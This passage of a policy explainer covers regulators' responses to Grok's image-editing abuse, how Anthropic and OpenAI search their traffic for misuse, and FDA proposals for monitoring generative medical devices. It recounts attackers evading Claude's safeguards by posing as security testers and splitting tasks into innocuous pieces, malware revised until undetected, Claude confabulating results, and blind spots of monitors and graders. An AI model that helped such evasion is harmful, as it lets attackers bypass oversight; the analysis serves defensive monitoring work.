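Other British rules do apply to it. The country's data protection regulator opened an investigation into X and xAI the same day, and since 6 February it has been a crime to create such an image or ask for one. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom has also planned a behavioural audit of X and Grok using accounts and devices it manages. This would give Ofcom evidence that doesn't depend on X's own records.

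Ofcom has not yet reached a provisional finding. On 14 October, it narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a fault that had let unverified users see some pornography (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and aims to publish another update this year.

The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok, and on 26 January opened a formal case under the DSA to examine whether X properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although X should have used them to consider what people would do with an image editor. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". By 3 December the case had no outcome. The Commission had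 already fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for giving researchers too little access to data, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned "nudification" systems, whether or not anyone shares the images they make. The ban, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), forbids selling, deploying or using a system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. General-purpose systems can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt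 design and abuse detection as examples.

The wording appears not to cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal, because a woman in a bikini is not showing her intimate parts in the usual legal sense or engaged in a sexual act. AI Forensics had warned in January that laws limited to explicit images do not cover such harm, including edits that remove a Muslim woman's hijab. The Commission may clarify the boundary in its guidelines. Its consultation on a draft runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

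Enforcement has barely begun. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, as NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. She is probably right about X, because existing law already required a risk assessment there. But the DSA does not cover Grok's own app, so the new ban fills a gap.

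## Misuse: how Anthropic and OpenAI search their traffic

Anyone could see the results when people misused Grok to undress strangers in photos, but most misuse of chatbots is harder to see. A spammer asks for a list of keywords, a fraudster for an email in better English, and a propagandist for a summary of last week's posts. The model gives each of them a good answer, so a reviewer who checks answers for mistakes will find nothing wrong.

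The harm from misuse depends on who is asking and what they do next, and it may be spread over hundreds of requests that each look innocent. People who misuse AI also adapt to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security software had detected the group's malware and, if it had, changed the malware until it went undetected. Anyone who monitors a chatbot should expect some users to revise their requests in the same way to get past its filters.

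Developers have to search their own traffic for misuse, because someone who loses money to a fraudulent email has no idea which chatbot wrote it and no reason to tell the developer. A bank, by contrast, usually learns about a fraud eventually because a customer disputes the payment.

### How Clio groups conversations

The best-documented search tool is Anthropic's Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". It uses five steps to sort a large sample of conversations into groups and describe each group, so that employees can see what people use Claude for without reading what they wrote (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

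1. **Extract facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation. Ordinary code can count the messages, while a model writes a one-sentence summary of the request and leaves out private details. If a baker mentions her name, her shop and her town while asking about a missed card payment, the summary might be "asks how a missed payment affects a loan application".
2. **Group similar conversations.** Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups the summaries whose numbers are close together.
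3. **Drop small groups.** A group stays only if it contains enough conversations from enough different accounts.
4. **Describe each group.** A model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. **Audit the descriptions.** Another prompt has a model look for private information in each description, and Clio removes any group where it finds some.

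The grouping in the second step uses k-means, a method from the 1950s. The analyst picks a number of groups, k, and the software places k centres among the embeddings. It assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats until little changes. Each round reduces, or at least never increases, the total

Σ (distance from a summary to the centre of its group)²

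Clio can sort millions of conversations into thousands of groups. It then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an employee can start from a few dozen broad categories and work down to narrower ones.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, a bank with as many conversations as NatWest, 12.9 million a year, could group them all for roughly $6,300 if they were about as long as those in the estimate. Having employees read them would cost thousands of times more.

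### How well the grouping works

To test Clio on conversations whose topics they already knew, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 of them in 20 categories and 15 languages. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about subjects such as illegal drugs and dangerous home surgery, it put 84% in the right category.

The second figure is more relevant to misuse. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and part to Claude's tendency to avoid such subjects, which affected both the test conversations and the sorting. But both tests were easier than the real task in that each category contained about 1,000 conversations on average, while a real criminal group might have a few dozen among millions.

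They also checked 200 real conversations by hand, half of them random and half already flagged as potentially harmful. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random ones and 98% of the flagged ones. Most errors came from long conversations about several subjects, where the summary left some out. The model usually kept the most harmful request, which matters most when looking for misuse.

To test how well privacy was protected, the researchers had a model rate 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. This fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and none of the final group descriptions had any. The rating model was right on 98% of a separate set of difficult examples.

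These results are encouraging, but they come with no mathematical guarantee, which Tamkin and colleagues say is hard to provide for free text. They also measure only accidental leaks. An attacker could create conversations designed to be grouped with a victim's, and a minimum group size gives little protection if the attacker controls most of the accounts in the group. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

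### What Anthropic found with it

For safety work, Anthropic keeps small groups, skips the audit, and lets a few authorised employees trace a result to individual accounts. The tool that finds abusers is therefore less private than the one that produces statistics about how people use Claude, although both have the same name.

In one large group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but employees investigated, concluded that one operation was running the accounts to produce spam, and banned them. Another group of accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. A third group belonged to people reselling access to Claude. Some of these users had varied their text enough to escape a search for matching phrases, but Clio still grouped them because it compares meanings.

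Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises, including in October 2024, when Claude first became able to operate a computer's mouse and keyboard, and in the run-up to that year's US elections. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit. This result is useful because people at the time were more worried about disinformation.

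The same approach has since been used for other purposes, including to search for disempowerment in Claude conversations. It is better suited to finding misuse than OpenAI's search for worsening moods, because a spammer's mood probably doesn't worsen when he gets the keywords he asked for.

### Where classifiers go wrong

Anthropic uses classifiers to detect known harms and Clio to look for patterns nobody has defined in advance. It also used Clio to find where the classifiers made mistakes. For each group of conversations, it compared the share the classifiers had flagged with Claude's rating, from 1 to 5, of how worrying the conversations were.

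The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so either one accounts for about half of the variation in the other. In some of the disagreements, the classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, probably because the personal details in a CV made the request look like an attempt to track somebody. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to "unconstrained" role-play.

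This comparison treats Claude's rating as correct. The rating agreed well with human ratings on 200 conversations, but the comparison can't reveal errors that Claude and the classifiers share. When the classifiers miss a conversation, the user still may not have gotten what they wanted, since Claude may have refused.

Neither method tells a developer who is behind an account. For that, employees have to read conversations and look for traces elsewhere.

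| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Known harms, in every message and in time to block them | New harms, and old ones in unfamiliar wording |
| Grouping | Patterns across many accounts that nobody thought to look for | Rare misuse, even if it is very serious |
| Account investigation | Who is responsible, and what else they have done | Anyone who has not already attracted attention |

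The methods work best in combination. An Anthropic employee reviews the accounts in a suspicious Clio group before the company bans anyone, because some innocent people will always end up in such groups.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be a campaign of computer intrusions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work without human help.

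The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a cybersecurity company testing its clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks and gave Claude each one without the context that would have shown its purpose. Real security testers send very similar requests every day. A stricter classifier might have stopped the attackers sooner, but Anthropic already knew from Clio that its classifiers flagged too many innocent questions about security.

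Anthropic eventually detected the attackers because of how much they did and for how long. A single request to examine a server can look like routine work, but a sustained series of them against 30 organisations is suspicious. Over about ten days, Anthropic's investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. By then the attackers had broken into a few of their targets' systems.

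Claude's confabulation slowed the attackers down a little. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so they had to check its claims.

Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers and working on earlier detection of this kind of attack. But the attackers' method has spread. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen it used by every type of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduces much of the set-up. This has also made investigations harder, because a sophisticated attack, which used to suggest a government with a large team, may now come from one person with a good model.

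### From a few posts to a false institute

Influence operations usually have to publish something, which gives investigators more evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a case that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel.

After reviewing the chat logs, the investigators read the institute's website. Of 36 articles they sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong name. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another called Germany's traffic light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. ChatGPT had written none of these articles, and OpenAI might never have found the institute if the operators had not used ChatGPT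 to write their social media posts.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported two more cases in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The larger one, which it calls "Dark Clark", was Russian and targeted Latin America. The users wrote mostly in Russian. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so they hid their location with VPNs, which route a connection through another country.

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports to an unnamed superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create propaganda, though they did produce some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. A classifier trained to recognise propaganda would have found little to flag in the progress reports.

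The reports gave investigators an unusual view of the whole operation. It centred on a research organisation that the operators ran through an invented woman called Mia Clark. The organisation paid real researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, counts more than 60 articles from the organisation, many containing original research.

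The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check each claim against outside evidence. In one case, they told their superior that they had posed as education officials in Lima and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured a controversial nationalist. OpenAI found some support for this claim in matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press.

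OpenAI did not name the organisation responsible. The operators had repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, a network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations, and had claimed credit for some of its work. Lautman adds that separate investigators had found invoices in July for Politology's subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude. They did not establish that those subscriptions were connected to Dark Clark.

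In the Iranian case, the operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The invented journalists had been publishing for over a year when OpenAI exposed them. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone read.

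OpenAI banned the accounts in both cases and informed the authorities. The bans are probably a modest setback, since anyone with a VPN can try to open a new account. Publishing the findings may be a bigger one, because editors can now look up the seven names.

### How much the AI mattered

OpenAI rates influence operations on a six-point scale of how far their content spreads. It put Dark Clark in Category 5, the highest rating it has assigned. It put the Iranian articles in Category 4 and the Iranian comments in Category 2. The Burke Institute reached only the lower end of Category 3.

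The ratings don't show that AI is making propaganda more effective, because they describe a whole operation, including the parts that people did by hand. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) reported that the company's services had not significantly increased the audience of the operations it had found. OpenAI also writes that both of the October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Among the 30 operations it has exposed, those that got into real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

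If AI mostly saves propagandists office work, the best evidence for a developer to look for will often be in routine requests for translations and summaries, which millions of honest people also make.

### Companies that choose their own cases

Almost everything in these accounts comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel ones. They show what misuse is possible, but not how common it is or whether it is increasing. The 30 operations OpenAI reported in two and a half years might be most of those on ChatGPT or a small fraction.

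The companies also have an interest in how they present misuse, since a report on a dangerous attack shows that the company is vigilant and that its model is powerful. WDBO notes that Anthropic published its September report while planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over the industry's conduct. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described Chinese accounts that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. OpenAI has an interest in how people see data centres, and many Americans with no link to China also complain about their electricity bills.

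None of this makes the reports false. Outsiders can check the public parts, such as the copied articles, and Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian espionage group's methods in July. The negative claims deserve the most caution. Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models in these cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, and it credits Mythos's safeguards against harmful cyber tasks. That may be right, but attackers who used those models more carefully would also be missing from the report, and Tamkin and colleagues themselves warn that Clio cannot prove that something isn't happening.

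The companies could make the reports much more informative, without helping attackers much, by including how many investigations they opened, how many led to bans, and how long each operation had used the model before anyone noticed.

### What the searches cannot see

Privacy protections hide small groups by design. Suppose a gang of fraudsters has 300 conversations among 10 million. A random sample of a million would contain about 30 of them. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size, and with that threshold the gang would almost certainly be missing from the results, even if the grouping worked perfectly. Removing the threshold solves this problem, but employees can then see groups that consist of one person with an unusual illness. Anthropic's arrangement, with strict rules for statistics and looser ones for a few safety investigators, seems a reasonable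 compromise. It depends on those investigators behaving well, which outsiders cannot check.

Intent is often impossible to read from text, and the fake security testers of 2025 are the clearest example. Tamkin and colleagues point out that a person can also spread a harmful project over several companies' models, so that no developer sees enough of it to be suspicious. The name on an account can mislead too. In one case from 2026, attackers used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks, and all their activity was recorded under a legitimate business's name.

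The search excludes some customers entirely. The published Clio results cover only people with free or individual paid accounts. For safety investigations, Anthropic also runs Clio on part of the traffic from businesses that build on Claude, but not on traffic from some trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. A bank has good reason to want such an agreement because its customers discuss their debts with its chatbot. A classifier can still check each message as it passes, but under the agreement the developer cannot search past conversations for patterns.

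The bank then has to do this itself, and it may be better placed than the developer to do so. If 40 new customers ask its chatbot in nearly the same words how soon they can move an incoming payment abroad, the questions would look routine to a developer. But the bank can also see that these customers all opened their accounts in the same week, which is a possible sign of money laundering.

Downloadable models are the largest gap. Once someone runs a model on their own computer, its developer receives no logs and can't ban them or stop them from removing the filters. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware, and asked it what more they could automate with DeepSeek, whose models are free to download. Better monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore push some criminals towards models that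 nobody monitors. Monitoring can still be worthwhile if switching slows them down or leaves them with a weaker model, but the number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how much harm a company has prevented.

Misuse of downloadable models has to be monitored where it causes harm. Email providers can look for phishing, social networks for fake accounts, and banks for suspicious payments. Much of the evidence against the Burke Institute could be found this way, since anyone could have compared its articles with the originals.

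### Sharing what they find

Companies already help one another, mostly by publishing. OpenAI's investigation of a Russian operation, described in *Operation “Stop News”* (2024), began with clues in a threat report by Meta, the owner of Facebook. In 2025, OpenAI used a report by Anthropic to connect an operation on Claude with people it had banned from ChatGPT the year before. But published reports are slow. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes activity from the previous December. Anthropic also shares information privately with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate, but outsiders can't tell how often or how quickly.

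Exchanging information more regularly would help AI companies most against people who use several models. If two companies each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an operation, at least one will notice it 75% of the time. If that company doesn't share what it found, the other may go on serving the same people. US law protects banks when they exchange information about suspected money laundering, and AI companies could ask for similar protection, limited to technical details and serious harms.

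Sharing would also let companies estimate how much they both miss, by a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one company has found 30 operations, another has found 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second company found a third of the first one's operations. If it finds a third of all operations, its 20 imply a total of

30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

The two lists contain 40 different operations, so both companies would have missed about 20 others. This estimate would be too low if both tend to catch the same careless operators, and too high if many operators use only one company's model. The companies would also have to exclude any case that one found through a tip from the other. Even so, a rough estimate of the number of missed cases would be more useful than another list of the most striking cases found.

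Sharing findings is dangerous because it spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly takes a security researcher for a criminal, she can now switch to another company's model. With a shared blacklist, she would lose access to all the companies' models at once, possibly without learning why. Companies can reduce this risk by investigating each other's findings themselves before they ban anyone, as OpenAI did with the clues from Meta.

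## Generative AI in medical devices: the FDA's 2026 proposals

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how to look for harm in their products, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require makers of medical devices to provide evidence before a device goes on sale and to monitor it afterwards. On 18 August 2026, in a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked the public how much evidence and monitoring it should require for devices that use generative AI. The paper is not draft or final guidance and changes no rules. The FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

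AI counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA does not usually regulate scheduling and billing tools. It also does not currently oversee commercial chatbots, according to MedTech Dive, even though many people ask them about their health.

### How the FDA handles earlier AI devices

Suppose a company builds software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. The input is always an X-ray and the output is always yes or no. The company can collect 1,000 X-rays from several hospitals, have radiologists agree on the right answer for each, and run the software on them. If 200 show a collapsed lung and the software finds 184, its sensitivity is 92%, give or take about four percentage points. Hospitals can expect roughly the same result as long as their patients and scanners resemble those in the test.

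After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, along with some malfunctions. This works better for a pacemaker that stops than for software that misses a collapsed lung, because the hospital may blame the illness or the doctor instead of the software. The FDA can address this by adding conditions for particular devices. The FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024), from the November meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee, gives the example of software that detects sepsis. For that software, the agency stressed controls such as a plan for checking performance after sale.

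Manufacturers can also agree on some updates with the FDA in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The company with the X-ray software might plan to retrain it every six months and release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in the test set. It could then update the software without a new submission. The FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, years before it published guidance on them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In that guidance, from August 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to notify users, monitor performance across institutions and define how far a model may shift, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

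Even for predictive models, monitoring after sale has been patchy. Keith Dreyer of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, told the committee that many AI devices with FDA clearance still lacked sufficient real-world oversight.

At the time of that meeting the FDA had authorised 950 AI devices, none of them generative. By September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that still none were generative. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, mentions an apparent exception, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025 and that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol operates behind it, which may be why the government does not count the product as generative.

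### Why a test set may not be enough

The FDA argues in the paper that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. For example, an app that answers patients' questions about 50 complaints, across 10 age groups, 100 common medicines and 20 existing conditions, would face a million combinations, without counting follow-up messages.

The company can't draw a random sample of conversations that haven't happened yet. If it could, the sample wouldn't need to include every combination, just as an opinion poll doesn't need to include every voter. But an average across the sample could still hide a rare combination in which a mistake would be fatal, such as pregnancy and the use of a blood thinner.

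The FDA proposes an approach based partly on how doctors qualify, since no examiner tests a doctor on every possible patient. The company would first test the finished product, not just the foundation model inside it, on benchmarks (large sets of test cases) covering up to ten abilities. One benchmark would check whether the device recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, and another would check weight-based doses.

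It would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The options range from running the device on old patient records to a full clinical trial. Shadow deployment falls between these two, with the device working on live cases while its outputs stay hidden from the people giving care.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the word "competency" because it implies that a system has a general, human-like ability. The Chamber would rather test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The objection is fair, because a model that passes an exam on chest pain may still fail when a patient describes the pain in slang, whereas a doctor who passes can probably handle the different wording. The FDA does propose tests with paraphrased questions, which would catch some of these failures.

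### Independence and consequence

The FDA suggests judging the risk of each function on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts. At the low end it gives information without directing anybody, as with a score for the risk of heart disease. Next it directs a person to do something, then it acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally it acts alone. The second scale is how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. Innolitics reproduces several of the paper's examples:

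| Function | What the software does | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises | Low |
| Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital | Advises | High |
| Telling a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin | Advises | High |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone | Lower than in the next row |
| Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts alone | Higher than in the row above |

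Under the FDA's proposals, adding "talk to your doctor" to a reply would not make it count as less directive. The FDA may treat tools for patients as riskier than tools for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. It would judge whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and end with an instruction. Telling every user to go to hospital would also count as a failure, so a company couldn't pass just by making its app very cautious.

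*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales to an existing medical device standard that considers the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, independence matters because less supervision makes an error more likely to reach a patient. A study that Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, a large radiology practice, presented at the 2024 meeting supports this. Experts reviewed 3,000 reports from a generative system and found clinically significant errors in 4.8% of the summaries it drafted. After radiologists edited the drafts, the rate was 1%. (The minutes also give 0.5% for drafts with expert oversight.) The system is now at least two years old, so the difference between the edited and unedited rates is more informative than the 4.8%.

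The scheme is still vague. The Chamber complains that neither companies nor FDA reviewers have a consistent way to place a device on either scale, and it fears that small differences in wording will lead to large differences in regulation. It also rejects the idea that a tool is riskier simply because patients use it. Covington notes that the FDA does not explain how the scheme relates to the agency's three existing device classes, or how much testing each level of risk would require.

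### Four ways to keep checking

The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring after sale and asks whether software could carry out some of it.

**Repeating the benchmarks.** The company reruns its original tests and compares the results with thresholds it set before sale. Suppose the patient app must handle at least 95% of 400 emergency scenarios correctly, and its actual rate is 97%. If nothing changes, the app will fall below the threshold in at most about one rerun in 100. If a new version handles only 93% correctly, it will fall below the threshold more than nine times in ten. Software can do the rerun cheaply, and Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics suggested in 2024 that companies do it every night.

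But rerunning the test shows only that the app can still answer the old questions. If doctors stop recommending a drug, an app that recommends it will keep passing until someone corrects the answer key. If the test questions are public, a supplier may also have trained its newest model on them, and the score could then rise while the advice got worse. The FDA recognises this problem, which researchers call contamination.

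**Having clinicians review a sample.** Independent clinicians read some of the real conversations and look for errors. If they read 300 and find no serious error, the device sounds very safe, but the result is weaker than it looks. When the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of reading n outputs without meeting one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is the solution of

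(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small rates this is almost exactly

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

So after 300 outputs without a failure, the reviewers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. The table applies the same rule to other sample sizes, assuming a clinician needs five minutes to review each output.

| Outputs read, none with a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Possible serious errors in 100,000 outputs | Reading time |
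|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 2,500 hours |

The first row often matters even in a larger review. If a tenth of the 300 conversations were in Spanish, the reviewers have read only 30 Spanish conversations, and up to 10% of the app's Spanish conversations could contain a serious error.

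The rule also assumes that the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they recognise only 80%, the limit for 300 outputs rises from 1% to 1.25%. Peter Elkin, a member of the committee, warned in 2024 that one clinician's correction may not be the true answer, and that reviewers may need several experts or a record of what later happened to the patient. Such records give medicine an advantage over banking. If the app tells a man with chest pain to rest and he has a heart attack that night, a hospital will have a record of the heart attack, but somebody still has to connect it to the app's advice.

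A company can learn more from the same amount of clinician time by choosing which conversations the clinicians read. Reviewing 300 random conversations about chest pain would put a 1% limit on the error rate where errors are most dangerous, whereas 300 random conversations on all topics might include only five about chest pain. The company would still need to review some random conversations from all topics to find dangers it had not thought of.

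The company monitors the device's inputs and outputs for drift. Dreyer told the committee that monitoring radiology software usually reveals when a change to a hospital's scanner settings has made the results worse. The hospital then restores the old settings or stops using the software for that purpose. Sometimes software becomes less useful without performing any worse. UC San Diego used an AI tool to look for COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and at first it influenced 20% of clinical decisions. The hospital dropped the tool in 2020 after ordinary COVID tests improved.

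Changes in a generative device's output are harder to interpret. If the share of users whom the app sends to hospital rises from 4% to 6%, the cause may be a flu outbreak or a model that has become more cautious. Rerunning the benchmark would help distinguish the two. If the app handles the old test cases exactly as before, the patients have probably changed.

The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring. These agents would include model graders and could read every conversation instead of a few hundred. Dale Webster of Google told the committee in 2024 that checking generative outputs still needed human judgement, which was slow and expensive. Graders have improved since then. If a language model judges answers in testing before sale, the FDA would require it to be as independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer as a human expert would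 have to be.

Shrestha proposed in 2024 that engineers and radiologists audit such a grader and accept it if they approve more than 95% of its decisions. That threshold could be far too easy to meet, because if 1% of outputs contain a serious error, a grader that never reports one is right 99% of the time. The auditors would have to measure the grader's sensitivity (the share of serious errors it catches) separately, as a bank would for its own grader.

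### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Lenz notes that existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about whether a device works, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

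Innolitics makes the manufacturers' case most forcefully. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and that the company must pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study could have predicted, and it continues after the model and the patients have changed. The FDA could therefore get more evidence while companies spend less. Innolitics sells this kind of work and has argued for the change since 2024, but its point about the limits of a study before sale is hard to dispute for a product whose supplier may replace the model within months. The Chamber adds that badly designed rules in either direction could delay patients' access to useful tools. Delay also harms patients if a device is better than the care they now get.

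A rough calculation illustrates how the change could affect patients. Suppose a device makes a serious error in 0.5% of cases and will serve 10,000 patients a month. In a shadow deployment of 3,000 cases before sale, the company would expect about 15 serious errors, none of which would reach a patient. If the FDA accepted 300 cases instead, the company would have a 22% chance of finding no serious errors. In that case, the device would go on sale and make about 50 serious errors a month. Clinicians who read 300 outputs at the end of each month would take 1.3 months on average to find the first serious error, by which time the device would have made about 64.

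The number of serious errors depends heavily on how many patients use the device at first. With 500 patients a month, it would make two or three serious errors a month, and the clinicians could read most of the outputs. Steven Posnack, another participant in the 2024 meeting, suggested such a limited phase between testing and a national launch. In the FDA's existing TEMPO pilot, companies collect data from real use without first getting the usual authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

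Patient advocates and researchers also want more monitoring, but not necessarily in exchange for weaker tests. At the 2024 meeting, Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked for strong monitoring and for the FDA to presume that some generative devices belong in Class III, its highest-risk category. He spoke before the agency had raised the idea of accepting weaker tests in return for more monitoring, but his position is hard to reconcile with it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she was pleased by the focus on monitoring because she considers current standards too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but said "that's not always happening".

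Her experience suggests that the main weakness of the exchange is enforcement. A company has a strong incentive to finish a study if it can't sell its device until then. Once the device is on sale, the company earns money whether or not it monitors properly, and hospitals may already depend on the device. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new powers to enforce the monitoring it describes.

Parts of the industry have also resisted new requirements for monitoring AI devices. AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, warned the FDA against "duplicative or prescriptive" ones, MedTech Dive reports. It prefers to rely on existing quality management rules and to adjust monitoring to the risk. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) says AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency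 to update its approval routes. If the FDA relaxed its tests now and companies later persuaded it to weaken the monitoring, patients would lose the protection of those tests without getting the monitoring meant to make up for it.

The exchange therefore seems reasonable for a device that recommends a cream for a rash, but a bad idea for one that orders stroke treatment by itself. For devices in between, the FDA could make authorisation conditional on a small launch and on performance thresholds agreed beforehand, so that a device that missed one would be withdrawn from sale without a long dispute.

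The FDA also asks who should do the monitoring. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing doctors and other providers say developers should be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). At the 2024 meeting, Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego argued that hospitals should share the responsibility by testing and monitoring devices locally. A device can work well in one hospital and badly in another, so a manufacturer that looks only at average performance could miss a serious local failure.

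But local monitoring takes staff and data systems that many hospitals don't have. Thomas Maddox, a committee member, worried that strict requirements would keep small and rural hospitals from getting AI tools. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and address the shortage of resources, according to the trade magazine 24x7. A sensible division of the work would have the manufacturer run the benchmarks and pay for the clinical reviews, while hospitals report what happened to patients. Patients could also report errors, and Grace Cordovano, a patient advocate, asked the committee for a formal way for them to do so.

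### When the supplier changes the model

Existing FDA rules assume that the manufacturer knows when its device has changed. Lenz explains that a company has to verify its design again if it changes the design after release. But a device built on someone else's foundation model can change without the manufacturer deciding to change it, as a bank's chatbot can.

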